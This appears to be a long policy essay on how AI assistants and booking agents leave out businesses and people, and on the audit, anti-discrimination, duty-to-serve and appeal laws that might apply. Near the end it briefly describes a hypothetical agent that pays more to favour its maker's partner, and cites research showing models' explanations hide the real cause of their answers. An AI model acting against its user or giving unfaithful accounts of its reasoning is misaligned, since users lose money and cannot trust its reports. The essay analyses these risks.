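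The first audit reports appeared in 2024. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists among them reports on Google Maps and Google Shopping, two services that affect whether a traveller finds a business. These audits check compliance with the Act's duties, such as the duty to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how the audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled that duty. The Act also requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but it sets no numerical test like the four-fifths ratio. Google Maps could therefore receive a positive opinion and still leave out most of the guesthouses in a poor district.

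Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request data from the platforms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) contrasts this outsider-led research with the paid audits. Researchers could, for example, request data on how often a map service showed businesses in each district to people searching nearby, which nobody can learn from a test account. They still depend on platforms to cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These rules would not cover a small company's booking agent.

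### Why agents are harder to audit

The model behind an agent may change several times a year, so yearly audits are too infrequent. An auditor can repeat a fixed set of requests after each update, and this is getting cheap. Morla and colleagues' benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model. Morla and colleagues keep some test cases secret because a developer who knew all of them could train a model to answer only those fairly.

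Assistants increasingly remember their users, so a fresh test account doesn't represent a real user well. Someone who has spent a year discussing debts and rent may get different hotel suggestions than a new user would, even if neither mentions income. An auditor could give synthetic users a long history, though an invented history will be tidier than a real one. Volunteers could share their own answers, but people who volunteer for an audit may be unusual, and no two have histories that differ in only one trait.

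Results from live websites vary for reasons unrelated to the user. A hotel may sell its last room between two matched requests, so an auditor should send both at nearly the same time and randomize which goes first.

Platform rules can forbid the most direct test. Imana and colleagues wanted to measure housing ads with and without Meta's system, but Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and may reject those that are not declared. They therefore used ads for other products and labelled one of each pair as housing. Testing whether an agent can book a United flight for a blind passenger would likewise be a breach of contract, because United bans agents. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms to test for discrimination is not in itself a crime under the main American hacking law, but the company can still close the auditor's account.

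To find omissions, which no single user can see, an auditor needs a list of what the assistant could have recommended, as the restaurant audit had. That list can have gaps too, particularly if it comes from the same online records the assistant relies on. A guesthouse that never went online would be missing from both. To count such places, the auditor would have to start from business licences or walk the streets.

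Few auditors look for such losses. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports that prominent audits of language models' decisions concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection. Laws also mostly target specified high-risk uses. This priority is sensible because one bad restaurant list harms a user far less than one lost job, but it overlooks the cumulative harm of such lists to a restaurant's owner.

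## Laws that require sellers and platforms to serve

An audit can show that an assistant never mentions a restaurant, but the owner can force the assistant's maker to change this only if the maker owes her a legal duty. Lawmakers have imposed such duties on other businesses for centuries. Some laws forbid companies to discriminate among customers. Others require them to accept everyone who can pay, serve particular neighbourhoods, accommodate disabled people, or open their systems to competitors. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these laws for sellers, so they cover a hotel that turns a traveller away much better than an assistant that leaves the hotel out of its answers.

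### Hotels, landlords and lenders

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires American hotels, restaurants and theatres to serve people of every race, religion and national origin. It exempts owner-occupied guesthouses with up to five rooms, and it does not cover most shops. An 1866 law gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, so it covers shops too, but a customer has to prove deliberate discrimination. The Fair Housing Act covers landlords, estate agents and mortgage lenders, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders of all kinds.

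Some of these laws fit AI intermediaries better than others. In 2023 a federal judge let Mary Louis and other renters pursue a fair housing claim against SafeRent, although the company only scored tenants and the landlord made the decision. A chatbot that steered black home buyers to mostly black postcodes might face a similar claim. It is harder to apply the 1964 Act to a chatbot that recommends restaurants, because the Act lists physical places, and in 2003 a federal court held that AOL's online chat rooms did not count as such a place. The owner of a restaurant that the chatbot leaves out has even less protection, since these laws mainly protect customers.

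The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that white business owners in the South, who had feared the 1964 Act, generally gained from it. One reason is that it applied to every competitor at once. A restaurant that desegregated alone could lose white customers to a segregated one next door, but the Act made it illegal for the other restaurant to stay segregated.

Housing law has a more mixed record. In 2012 HUD, the federal housing department, ran about 8,000 paired tests. Agents refused black renters outright less often than in the first national tests in 1977, but still mentioned roughly 11 per cent fewer flats to them than to white renters. The law does not account for all of the decline in refusals. But omission, which the customer cannot see, clearly persisted more than refusal did, and AI intermediaries exclude people mostly by omission.

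### Disparate impact after the executive order

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. That December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its fair housing rule on disparate impact, and in August it proposed the same change the Justice Department had made (HUD, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further by finalising a rule on credit, which took effect on 21 July. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

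| Area | Disparate impact in US federal law, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Supreme Court rulings allow claims |
| Housing | A 2015 Supreme Court ruling allows claims; HUD has proposed deleting its rule |
| Credit | The CFPB's rule excludes claims; civil rights groups are challenging it in court |
| Programmes with federal money | Private claims need proof of intent; agencies are dropping their own rules |
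| Broadband | An appeals court struck down the rule in May 2026 |
| Hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery | Claims mostly need proof of intent |

The CFPB also narrowed its ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, that ban had stopped lenders from avoiding black neighbourhoods when they opened branches or advertised. The change matters for AI intermediaries because lenders can let advertising software such as Meta's choose who sees their ads. Rouzer's organisation represents the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed on 29 October, the second against the rule according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

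Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. That change helped defeat a broad reading of the broadband law, and it means the CFPB's narrow reading of the credit law gets no special weight. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. In housing, the 2015 ruling would still stand if HUD's rule were removed. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* expects the main effect to be more complex claims, which is a problem for tenants who seldom have a lawyer.

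Enforcement has weakened faster than the law itself. HUD now gives priority to cases with clear evidence of intent to discriminate, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 housing complaints handled by private groups and the Justice Department in 2025, 13 per cent fewer than in 2024. NFHA doubts that discrimination fell, because funding cuts forced some of these groups to close temporarily. HUD refused to share its figures, so nobody outside the department can check the national total.

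HUD's main argument is that disparate impact liability pushes companies into the discrimination the law forbids, because a company afraid of unequal results will use race to even them out. Meta's system for housing ads gives this some support, since it changes bids according to the estimated racial mix of the audience. But a company can often reduce a disparity by changing a rule for everyone. SafeRent's settlement, for example, covers voucher holders of every race, and a platform could shorten a 14-year ban for burglary to seven years without knowing any guest's race.

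### The states go their own way

Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey preserved or strengthened the disparate impact doctrine in lending, while a similar effort stalled in Delaware. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) defended the doctrine to HUD as a tool against zoning rules, English-only policies and the use of criminal records, among other practices.

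New Jersey's rule of December 2025 is the most relevant to AI intermediaries because it covers hotels and restaurants as well as jobs, housing and loans, and deals with automated decision-making. If a New Jersey hotel refused prepaid cards, and this affected one ethnic group more than others, the hotel might have to justify its policy. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September to block the rule, objecting that a challenger could rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and that lenders would have to prove no fairer method existed (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

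The first complaint has some merit, since a lender whose applicants differ from the local population could look discriminatory without treating anyone unfairly. But if the lender's advertising never reached black neighbourhoods, its own applicants would be the wrong group to compare against, because the exclusion happened before anybody applied. Someone auditing an AI assistant has the same choice between counting the people it refused and counting those it never reached.

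### Taking everyone who can pay

Common carriers, such as railways, airlines and telephone companies, have to accept anyone who pays and follows reasonable rules. United therefore has to carry a traveller but can refuse her AI agent. Many American states have declared by law that ride-hailing companies are not common carriers, and AI assistants are not common carriers either.

Cities commonly forbid taxi drivers to refuse passengers, but such a rule may do little on its own. In the Los Angeles test, taxi services discriminated far more than Uber and Lyft, and a passenger whom a taxi failed to pick up had no evidence of a refusal.

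Universal service goes further, requiring a company to serve everyone in its territory, usually at similar prices and with a subsidy. The US Postal Service has this duty, which helps explain why it kept delivering east of the Anacostia River when Amazon's vans stopped. Universal service can be expensive. Thomas Hazlett and Scott Wallsten estimated that federal telephone subsidies had cost more than $100,000 for each household that gained service. The figure depends on how many homes companies would have connected anyway, but it shows the risk of paying companies to serve places without checking whether they would have done so unpaid.

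Congress took an intermediate approach to broadband. In 2021 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write rules preventing "digital discrimination" by income, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. Discrimination laws seldom cover income, but including it would have mattered in Cleveland, where poor areas had the slow lines. The FCC's 2023 rule banned practices with unequal effects unless a company could show genuine technical or economic problems. It covered broadband companies and any other entity that "otherwise" affected access, which might have included a chatbot recommending internet plans.

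In *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission*, the Eighth Circuit struck down the FCC's whole broadband discrimination rule on 6 May 2026. The judges compared the broadband law with the job and housing laws under which the Supreme Court had allowed disparate impact claims. Those laws refer to consequences, in phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", while the broadband law forbids discrimination "based on" a trait. The judges also decided that the rule covered too many kinds of business.

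The FCC still has an "unfinished obligation" to write rules, according to the ruling quoted in Telecompetitor's *Eighth Circuit Knocks Out Biden-Era Digital Discrimination FCC Rules*. A rule limited to deliberate discrimination might change very little, because the FCC had found "little or no evidence" that such discrimination kept people offline. Nobody knows whether the broader rule would have worked. The FCC had never used this authority, according to Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*.

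### Lending where the bank takes deposits

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 comes closest among American laws to imposing a duty to serve particular places. Congress passed it partly in response to redlining. Federal examiners grade how well a bank meets the credit needs of its local communities, including poorer neighbourhoods, and regulators consider the grade when the bank applies to merge or open branches. The Act does not require banks to make any particular loan, and they must still lend safely. It does not cover mortgage companies that take no deposits, or an AI intermediary that only compares lenders.

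The Community Reinvestment Act favours neighbourhoods with incomes below 80 per cent of the median for the surrounding area. When officials redrew Philadelphia's metropolitan boundaries, the median changed, and some neighbourhoods lost their status although nothing in them had changed. Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura of the Philadelphia Fed used this to test the Act's effects. They found that lending for house purchases by banks under the Act fell by more than 10 per cent in those neighbourhoods. Other lenders replaced about half of the loss, often with more expensive loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

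A national study by Jacob Conway and colleagues found that the Act had little effect on how much residents borrowed. Both results can be right, since a bank can earn credit by buying existing loans without adding a borrower. The Act may also encourage some bad loans. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that banks lent about 5 per cent more per quarter around their examinations, and that these loans defaulted about 15 per cent more often. If 2 in 100 loans normally defaulted, about 2.3 in 100 of these would. Critics disputed the comparison, but any examination gives companies a reason to improve their numbers just before it.

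### Shopping across European borders

The European Union's geo-blocking regulation, which has applied since December 2018, requires sellers to treat customers from other member countries like local ones in certain cases. A hotel in Spain cannot refuse a guest because she lives in Poland. A shop must sell her a television if she collects it or has it sent to an address in the shop's normal delivery area, but it need not deliver to Poland. Exceptions include transport, banking and films.

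The regulation also covers many online services. It should generally prevent a company from selling an AI subscription to Germans while refusing Maltese customers because of where they live, which removes some of the disadvantage of living in a small country. It does not stop a company from staying out of the EU altogether.

The evidence on the effects of the EU's geo-blocking regulation is limited. Before the regulation, a European Commission test found that only 37 per cent of shopping websites let customers from another member country reach the last step of a purchase. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the regulation had solved some problems, but that enforcement varied widely and many consumers did not know their rights. Fines ranged from €26 in one country to €5 million in another, and the smallest might not deter a shop from refusing foreign customers.

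### Disabled customers

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires hotels, shops and other public places to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled people. Courts disagree about whether it applies to businesses that operate only online. A European accessibility law has covered online shops since June 2025, with exceptions for the smallest businesses. An AI assistant that sells things could also be covered, which would give blind users a right to an interface they can use.

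Web accessibility has improved slowly. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of a million popular websites each year. It found failures on 97.8 per cent of them in 2019 and 94.8 per cent in 2025. Automated scans count small faults as well as serious ones, but the results are still weak evidence that 35 years of American disability law have worked online. The duty to carry guide dogs is much clearer, yet the Justice Department sued Uber in 2025 over drivers who refused them.

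A disabled customer could argue that a shop must make an exception for her to its ban on AI agents, just as a shop that bans dogs must admit guide dogs. The argument seems strong if she cannot use the shop's website without an agent. Airlines come under a separate law, whose rules require accessible websites but do not mention AI agents. If a passenger made the same argument, an airline could reply that its website already meets the standard, even if she still finds it unusable.

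### Assistants and the Digital Markets Act

Britain's open banking rules required the largest banks to give authorised apps access to customers' accounts if the customers gave permission. The regulator approves the apps, so a bank does not decide which of its rivals get access. About 15 million users had connected an app by mid-2025. No general American law gives shopping agents a similar right, and courts are still deciding who can authorise these agents.

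The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and bars them from ranking their own products above similar ones from competitors. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Act covered seven companies and 23 services in April, including Google Search, Google Maps and Booking.com. An AI feature inside one of these services can already come under the Act, but a separate chatbot is covered only if it fits one of the Act's categories. ICLE, a research centre sceptical of the Act, points out that a new AI company can stay outside it whatever the company's size. CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025) considers whether AI agents might count as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants, among other services.

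The Commission concluded that the Act needs no amendment, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026) reports that large technology companies were giving officials the user numbers for their assistants in June. To be designated, a service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. For a virtual assistant, the business users are the developers who build for it, so a restaurant the assistant recommends would not count.

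Some in the hotel business want more than designation. In Hospitality Net's *AI's new gatekeepers*, Brad Brewer, whose company sells AI booking technology to hotels, proposes that assistants admit every supplier that meets published technical criteria, explain their rankings and label paid placements. This would help hotels with good software, but a guesthouse with only a phone number and a road sign would need help to meet the criteria.

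Early results under the DMA suggest that opening a platform does not always help the smallest sellers. In reviewing its own law, the Commission cites a surge in the use of alternative browsers and more than 40 companies using new access to data. But Google reported that free clicks through to hotels' own websites fell by as much as 30 per cent after it gave comparison sites more room on its search pages to comply with the law. Google has an interest in making the law look bad, but the result is plausible because the rivals who gain access to an intermediary's customers are often other intermediaries.

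ICLE objects that AI is a collection of different technologies and so makes no sense as a single regulated category. That is a fair objection to listing "AI", but a weaker one to listing assistants that choose among businesses, since that category is defined by what the service does. The choice of category also affects which duties apply. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* reports an argument that the ban on tying one service to another applies only between listed categories, so it may not stop Google from using its other services to promote Gemini.

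### Cost, safety and choice of channel

Companies object that a duty to serve makes them lose money. Suppose one postcode costs a delivery company an extra $1 on each of 50,000 parcels a year. Spread over the company's 5 million parcels in the city, that $50,000 adds one cent to each. The cost is a serious problem only if it is much larger, as in remote areas, or if competitors without the duty can take the profitable customers. A subsidy can cover the larger costs, provided that regulators check how many people would have had the service anyway. Applying the duty to every company, as the 1964 Act did for restaurants, removes the advantage of competitors without it.

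Safety is a better reason to refuse, since a driver or host may face harm that a refund cannot undo. Existing laws allow for this, for example by exempting small guesthouses where the owner lives. A duty to deliver could let a company suspend service after specific attacks if it tells customers and reviews the decision every month.

Sellers also want to choose where they sell. The EU's top court accepted in 2017 that a maker of luxury cosmetics could forbid its retailers to sell on outside marketplaces. A restaurant should be free to take bookings only by phone, and forcing every seller to accept every agent would also expose sellers to badly made agents. But sellers have a stronger claim to choose their sales channels than to choose their customers, and a seller that refuses a verified agent working for someone who cannot use its website is also refusing that customer.

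In 2024 the US Supreme Court wrote that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards. The maker of an AI assistant could argue that the assistant's list of restaurants is also speech. If courts agreed, a law dictating the list would be hard to defend in the United States. Laws that require labels on advertisements or forbid housing discrimination are easier to defend.

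### What an assistant with ten slots could owe

A railway can add carriages to fit more passengers, but an assistant listing ten restaurants has to leave out the rest. A law therefore could not require the assistant to include every restaurant in every answer, but it could require the assistant to consider them all, because its maker can allow any number of candidates. A city could supply its register of licensed food businesses, which the assistant would have to search alongside the web. This would fix some of the omissions caused by missing data, but a model can still ignore places on its list, as the restaurant audit found.

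Researchers on search engines have proposed sharing attention as well. Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims (2018) suggested that exposure should be proportional to merit, using the standard assumption that position *j* in a list gets attention

1 / log₂(1 + *j*).

The top position gets an attention score of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. If one restaurant suits 80 per cent of diners and another suits 79 per cent, always listing the better one first gives the other 37 per cent less attention. Swapping them in half of the answers gives each about 0.82. The eleventh restaurant, which may be nearly as good, gets no attention unless the assistant sometimes lists it.

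One way to do this is to reserve one slot for restaurants that are rarely shown but meet a basic standard. With 600 such restaurants and 30,000 requests a month, each would appear 50 times a month. If 2 per cent of mentions led to a visit, each would gain one party a month. Users would lose little. If the usual tenth choice suits half of users and a rotated one suits 30 per cent, the list would have 0.2 fewer suitable places on average. But one extra party a month will not save a failing restaurant, so rotation would mainly help new places get their first reviews.

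Rotation would also encourage cheating. Someone who registered 600 fake restaurants would get half of the reserved slots, so the assistant's operator would have to check business licences. Publishing the exact formula behind the other nine slots would help sellers with the resources to rewrite their listings constantly. A rule could instead require operators to publish the entry conditions and any payments, and show the formula only to an auditor.

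A looser duty, which could be modelled on the Community Reinvestment Act, would apply to areas and not to individual restaurants. An examiner could compare each district's share of recommendations with its share of the city's qualified restaurants. A district with 8 per cent of the restaurants and 2 per cent of the recommendations would have a ratio of 0.25. The maker would then have to explain the gap or narrow it, but would not have to recommend any particular place. It might have a good explanation, such as the district being far from where most users are when they ask. The examiner would have to define "qualified" without relying on the number of reviews, perhaps by using hygiene inspections, because districts that visitors already avoid would have few reviews and so would seem to have few qualified restaurants.

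## Notice, explanation and appeal

A duty to serve does little for someone who never learns that a company refused her, or why. Laws on contestability try to fix this by giving people a way to find out about decisions and challenge them. In practice, a person has to learn of the decision, see the grounds for it, correct any wrong data, reach a human with the power to reverse the decision, and get redress, such as compensation or a working account. Failing at an early step usually blocks the later ones, since people cannot correct data they have not seen.

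### A ban with no reasons

In October 2021 Renae Macheda tried to book a place to stay in Sydney and found that Airbnb had closed her account. *Is Airbnb using an algorithm to ban users from the platform?* (2022), a report by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, describes her case. She had never had a dispute with a host. In an email, Airbnb claimed to have done a thorough review but gave no reason for closing the account. It barred her from opening another and wrote, "we won't be able to offer you additional support on this matter".

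Macheda got no further than the first step. Without knowing the grounds, she could not tell whether Airbnb had confused her with someone else, objected to something she had done, or acted on a score. In 2017 Airbnb bought a company with patented software that rated people's trustworthiness from online data, including signs of traits such as narcissism. CHOICE could not establish whether Airbnb used the software in Australia, and Airbnb did not address this in its reply to detailed questions.

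Airbnb did give a reason to a Melbourne masseur whom the report calls Rick Andrews. It had linked his account to online advertisements for adult services. He offers erotic massage, so the data may well have been accurate, and a right to correct it would not have helped him. He needed someone who could reconsider whether his job was a good reason to refuse him accommodation.

From 10 December 2026, a small change to Australian law will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to software. Airbnb's policy already included a broad statement that automated processes could restrict accounts, but Macheda learned nothing from it about her own case.

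### How the main laws compare

Each law in the table applies only to certain companies and decisions, and the two state laws start in January 2027.

| Law | Learn of the decision | See the grounds | Correct the data | Reach a human who can reverse it | Get redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes | Who supplied the report | Yes | No | Can sue the supplier |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes | If software decided alone | Compensation |
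| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | Complaint to a regulator |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Non-binding ruling by an outside body |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | Yes | If "commercially reasonable" | Only the attorney general can enforce it |
| California | Yes | On request | Under a separate right | Appeal, or an opt-out beforehand | Only public authorities can enforce it |

### Disputing a credit or background report

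The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit bureaus and companies that sell background checks. Landlords, lenders, insurers and employers who refuse someone partly because of such a report must tell the person and name the supplier. The person can then get a free copy and dispute errors. The supplier usually has 30 days to check, and must delete anything it cannot verify. In a Federal Trade Commission study from 2012, 26 per cent of participants found a potentially important error in at least one of their three credit reports, and about one in five of all participants got a report changed after disputing it.

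This makes correction the Act's strongest step, but it does nothing about a harsh rule that a company applies to accurate data. The supplier of the report doesn't make the decision, and the notice has to say so. That is why the screening company could not help Ashley, whom Airbnb banned over her loose dog. The Act also doesn't cover a company's own records. If the ride company closed the traveller's account because it had mixed up two of its customers, the Act doesn't require it to notify her.

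### Europe's right to a human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make them if a contract requires it, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

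A lender could try to avoid these rules by leaving the scoring to another company. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The ruling helps against correlated exclusion, because someone with a poor score can challenge it at its source instead of appealing to each lender. But if a human really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 probably does not apply.

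A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that providing a complex formula would not be enough. The customer was entitled to a clear account of how the data was actually used, and the court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must see the information and decide how much to disclose.

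An invented example shows why the court's suggestion is good. Suppose a score gives 0.5 points for each year at the same address and 2 points for each €10,000 of income, and the pass mark is 10. Someone whose record shows two years and €30,000 scores 1 + 6 = 7. She needs to be told that she would have passed with six more years at her address or €15,000 more income. If she has actually lived there for eight years, she will then know to correct her address record.

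In November 2025, as part of a larger package, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and will now negotiate a final text, so the change is not yet law.

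The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right fills a gap in Article 22 because it applies even if a human made the final decision. It covers only listed high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, not hotels, rides or shopping. The Council gave final approval to changes to the EU's AI rules in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission had proposed the changes partly to give companies more time before the high-risk rules apply, so few people are likely to have used the right yet.

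### Appeals against platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform must give a user specific reasons if it removes or demotes something she posted, or closes her account because of it. All but the smallest platforms must also handle complaints for free and cannot leave the decisions entirely to software. Booking.com should therefore give a guesthouse owner its reasons if it demotes her listing for breaking its rules. The Act gives her no such right if the listing simply ranks low. The duty to give reasons may also not cover a ban based on a background check rather than on something the user posted.

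A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body. There are eleven, all free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, 2026). One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September and overturned about three-quarters of platforms' decisions in the cases where it could review the content (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). It also takes disputes about fake reviews on Google Maps, so a café owner can use it too.

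A dispute body could reverse 75 per cent of the cases it sees even if platforms got only 5 per cent of their decisions wrong. For example, a platform might make a million decisions and get 50,000 wrong. If 300 of the people it wronged went to a dispute body, along with 100 of the other 950,000, a body that ruled correctly would reverse 300 of its 400 cases. The other 49,700 mistakes would never reach it. Sullivan and colleagues also worry that the fees reward bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but they can ignore the rulings.

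Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Very large search engines must assess their risks and undergo audits, but the duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply to services that host what users post, so a restaurant that ChatGPT never mentions gains no right to complain.

### Colorado and California

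Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, replaces an earlier AI act that never took effect. It requires companies to tell people when software will materially influence a decision about education, a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or public services. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong facts, though not scores or predictions, and ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision and who "does not default to the system output". This demanding standard applies only to the extent "commercially reasonable", and a company that makes thousands of small refusals could argue that such a review is never commercially reasonable.

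Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, and only to larger businesses, such as those with revenue above about $28 million. These businesses must generally let people opt out beforehand or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. But California defines housing more broadly than Colorado. Its definition includes any "sleeping place", even for a temporary stay (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026), while Colorado covers only the lease or purchase of residential property. A ban from a booking platform could therefore fall under California's rules, but probably not Colorado's. California's rules would not apply, though, if an employee with real authority reviewed each ban. Airbnb told Macheda that it had reviewed her case, but she would have had no way to check who did.

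Redress is the weakest step in both states. In Colorado only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Lawmakers set aside $46,190 for the work in its first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. California dropped a proposal that would have required businesses, when refusing a privacy request, to tell the person that they could complain to the authorities, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

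Colorado's rules were still under debate in the autumn. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm, notes that the August draft would require companies to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, so an employer whose software could not produce them would have to stop using it for such decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026). The attorney general has promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

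The Chamber has a fair complaint about timing, since the final rules may appear only days before companies have to follow them. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the whole law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The case for giving people specific reasons is still strong. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that a right to human review is useful only if people can first identify and investigate the grounds of a decision. Macheda could have asked for review repeatedly without having anything new to tell the reviewer.

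### When nobody was refused

All these rights depend on a company making a decision about a person or their content. If an assistant never mentions a guesthouse, or shows a traveller three hotels where her neighbour would have seen eight, there is no refusal to explain or appeal. Colorado's law expressly excludes search, advertising and product recommendations. European regulators' guidance treats most targeted advertising as too minor in its effects to fall under Article 22.

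American credit law has had the same gap for decades. Lenders may buy lists of people whose credit files meet their criteria and send offers only to them. People who don't meet the criteria get no notice, because they never applied and so nobody turned them down.

The gap has a practical cause. If an assistant gets 30,000 requests a month for restaurants in a city that has 600, and names ten each time, it leaves out 590 per request. Notifying restaurants of every omission would take 17.7 million notices a month, almost all about sensible choices. A remedy for omission therefore has to work with summaries, totals or samples.

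### Telling users what was dropped

The easiest remedy is for an assistant to tell its user what it filtered out. A line such as "nine hotels do not accept guests under 21, and four hotel websites blocked me" would let a traveller phone one of those four hotels. She could also open the full list, though most people won't.

The summary should come from a record of what the software did at each step, because a language model's own account of its reasons can be wrong. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by reordering the options in example questions so that the right answer was always first. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the order of the options. It is easy to record the use of a fixed rule, such as a minimum age, but much harder to record the effect of a vague preference inside the model, such as a bias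 against a neighbourhood. The summary also cannot mention a guesthouse that the software never considered as a candidate.

Users could also compare their answers with ones produced without their profile. If the Digital Services Act's duty to offer recommendations without profiling covers ChatGPT's hotel lists, which is not yet clear, a traveller could ask for lists with and without profiling and see which hotels are missing from her personalised one. This would reveal hotels left out because of her profile, but not those the assistant leaves out for everybody.

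### A log that belongs to the user

An agent's log would record the options it considered, the sites that turned it away and the rule that removed each option. It matters who keeps the log, because the agent's maker may have interests of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys it for $450 because its maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the benefit of the person it represents. The AI agent's user may never know that the cheaper offer existed.

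If the law extended a duty of loyalty to the makers of AI agents, a user could bring a claim with the agent's log as evidence. The log would have to be in a standard format and stored where the maker could not edit it. Keeping it would take little computing power but would create a privacy risk, since a year of searches can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or an affair. A suspicious spouse, an insurer or a hacker would find it valuable. Storing the log on the user's device and deleting entries after, say, six months would reduce the risk, but it would also limit how far back the user could look for a pattern.

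One person's log is weak evidence of discrimination because it doesn't show what other people got. If a few thousand users donated their logs, a researcher could compare the results of the same request in different districts. Users could fake entries to damage a seller, so the researcher would have to repeat suspicious requests before accusing anyone.

### Letting businesses ask

A restaurant owner has no log showing how often an AI assistant considers or recommends her restaurant. A right to query her visibility would let her ask for these counts and compare them with the average for similar places nearby. If the assistant had considered her restaurant 4,000 times and recommended it twice, the problem would be the ranking. If both counts were zero, that would suggest the assistant had no record of the restaurant, which is much easier to fix.

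Google already shows website owners how often their pages appear in search results, so a large company can provide such figures. A 2019 EU regulation requires platforms and search engines to publish the main factors behind their rankings, but it doesn't entitle a business to its own figures. The Commission has proposed repealing it, largely because newer laws overlap with it.

Sellers would use the figures to game the ranking. A restaurant that could check every day might rewrite its listing each morning and keep whatever worked, while a monthly report would give it only twelve tries a year. Operators would also need to verify that the person asking owns the business, and to round small numbers so that nobody could work out who had searched. A right to ask would still favour owners who know it exists and have time to use it.

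### Complaints by groups

Group complaints work better than individual ones when people or places are left out, because the pattern is visible only across many cases. Amazon's customers in Washington each saw only their own late parcels, and it took the attorney general to reveal the pattern. A restaurant association or a city could do the same for a district that AI assistants leave out, using an audit as evidence. GDPR already lets non-profit organisations complain on behalf of people who ask them to.

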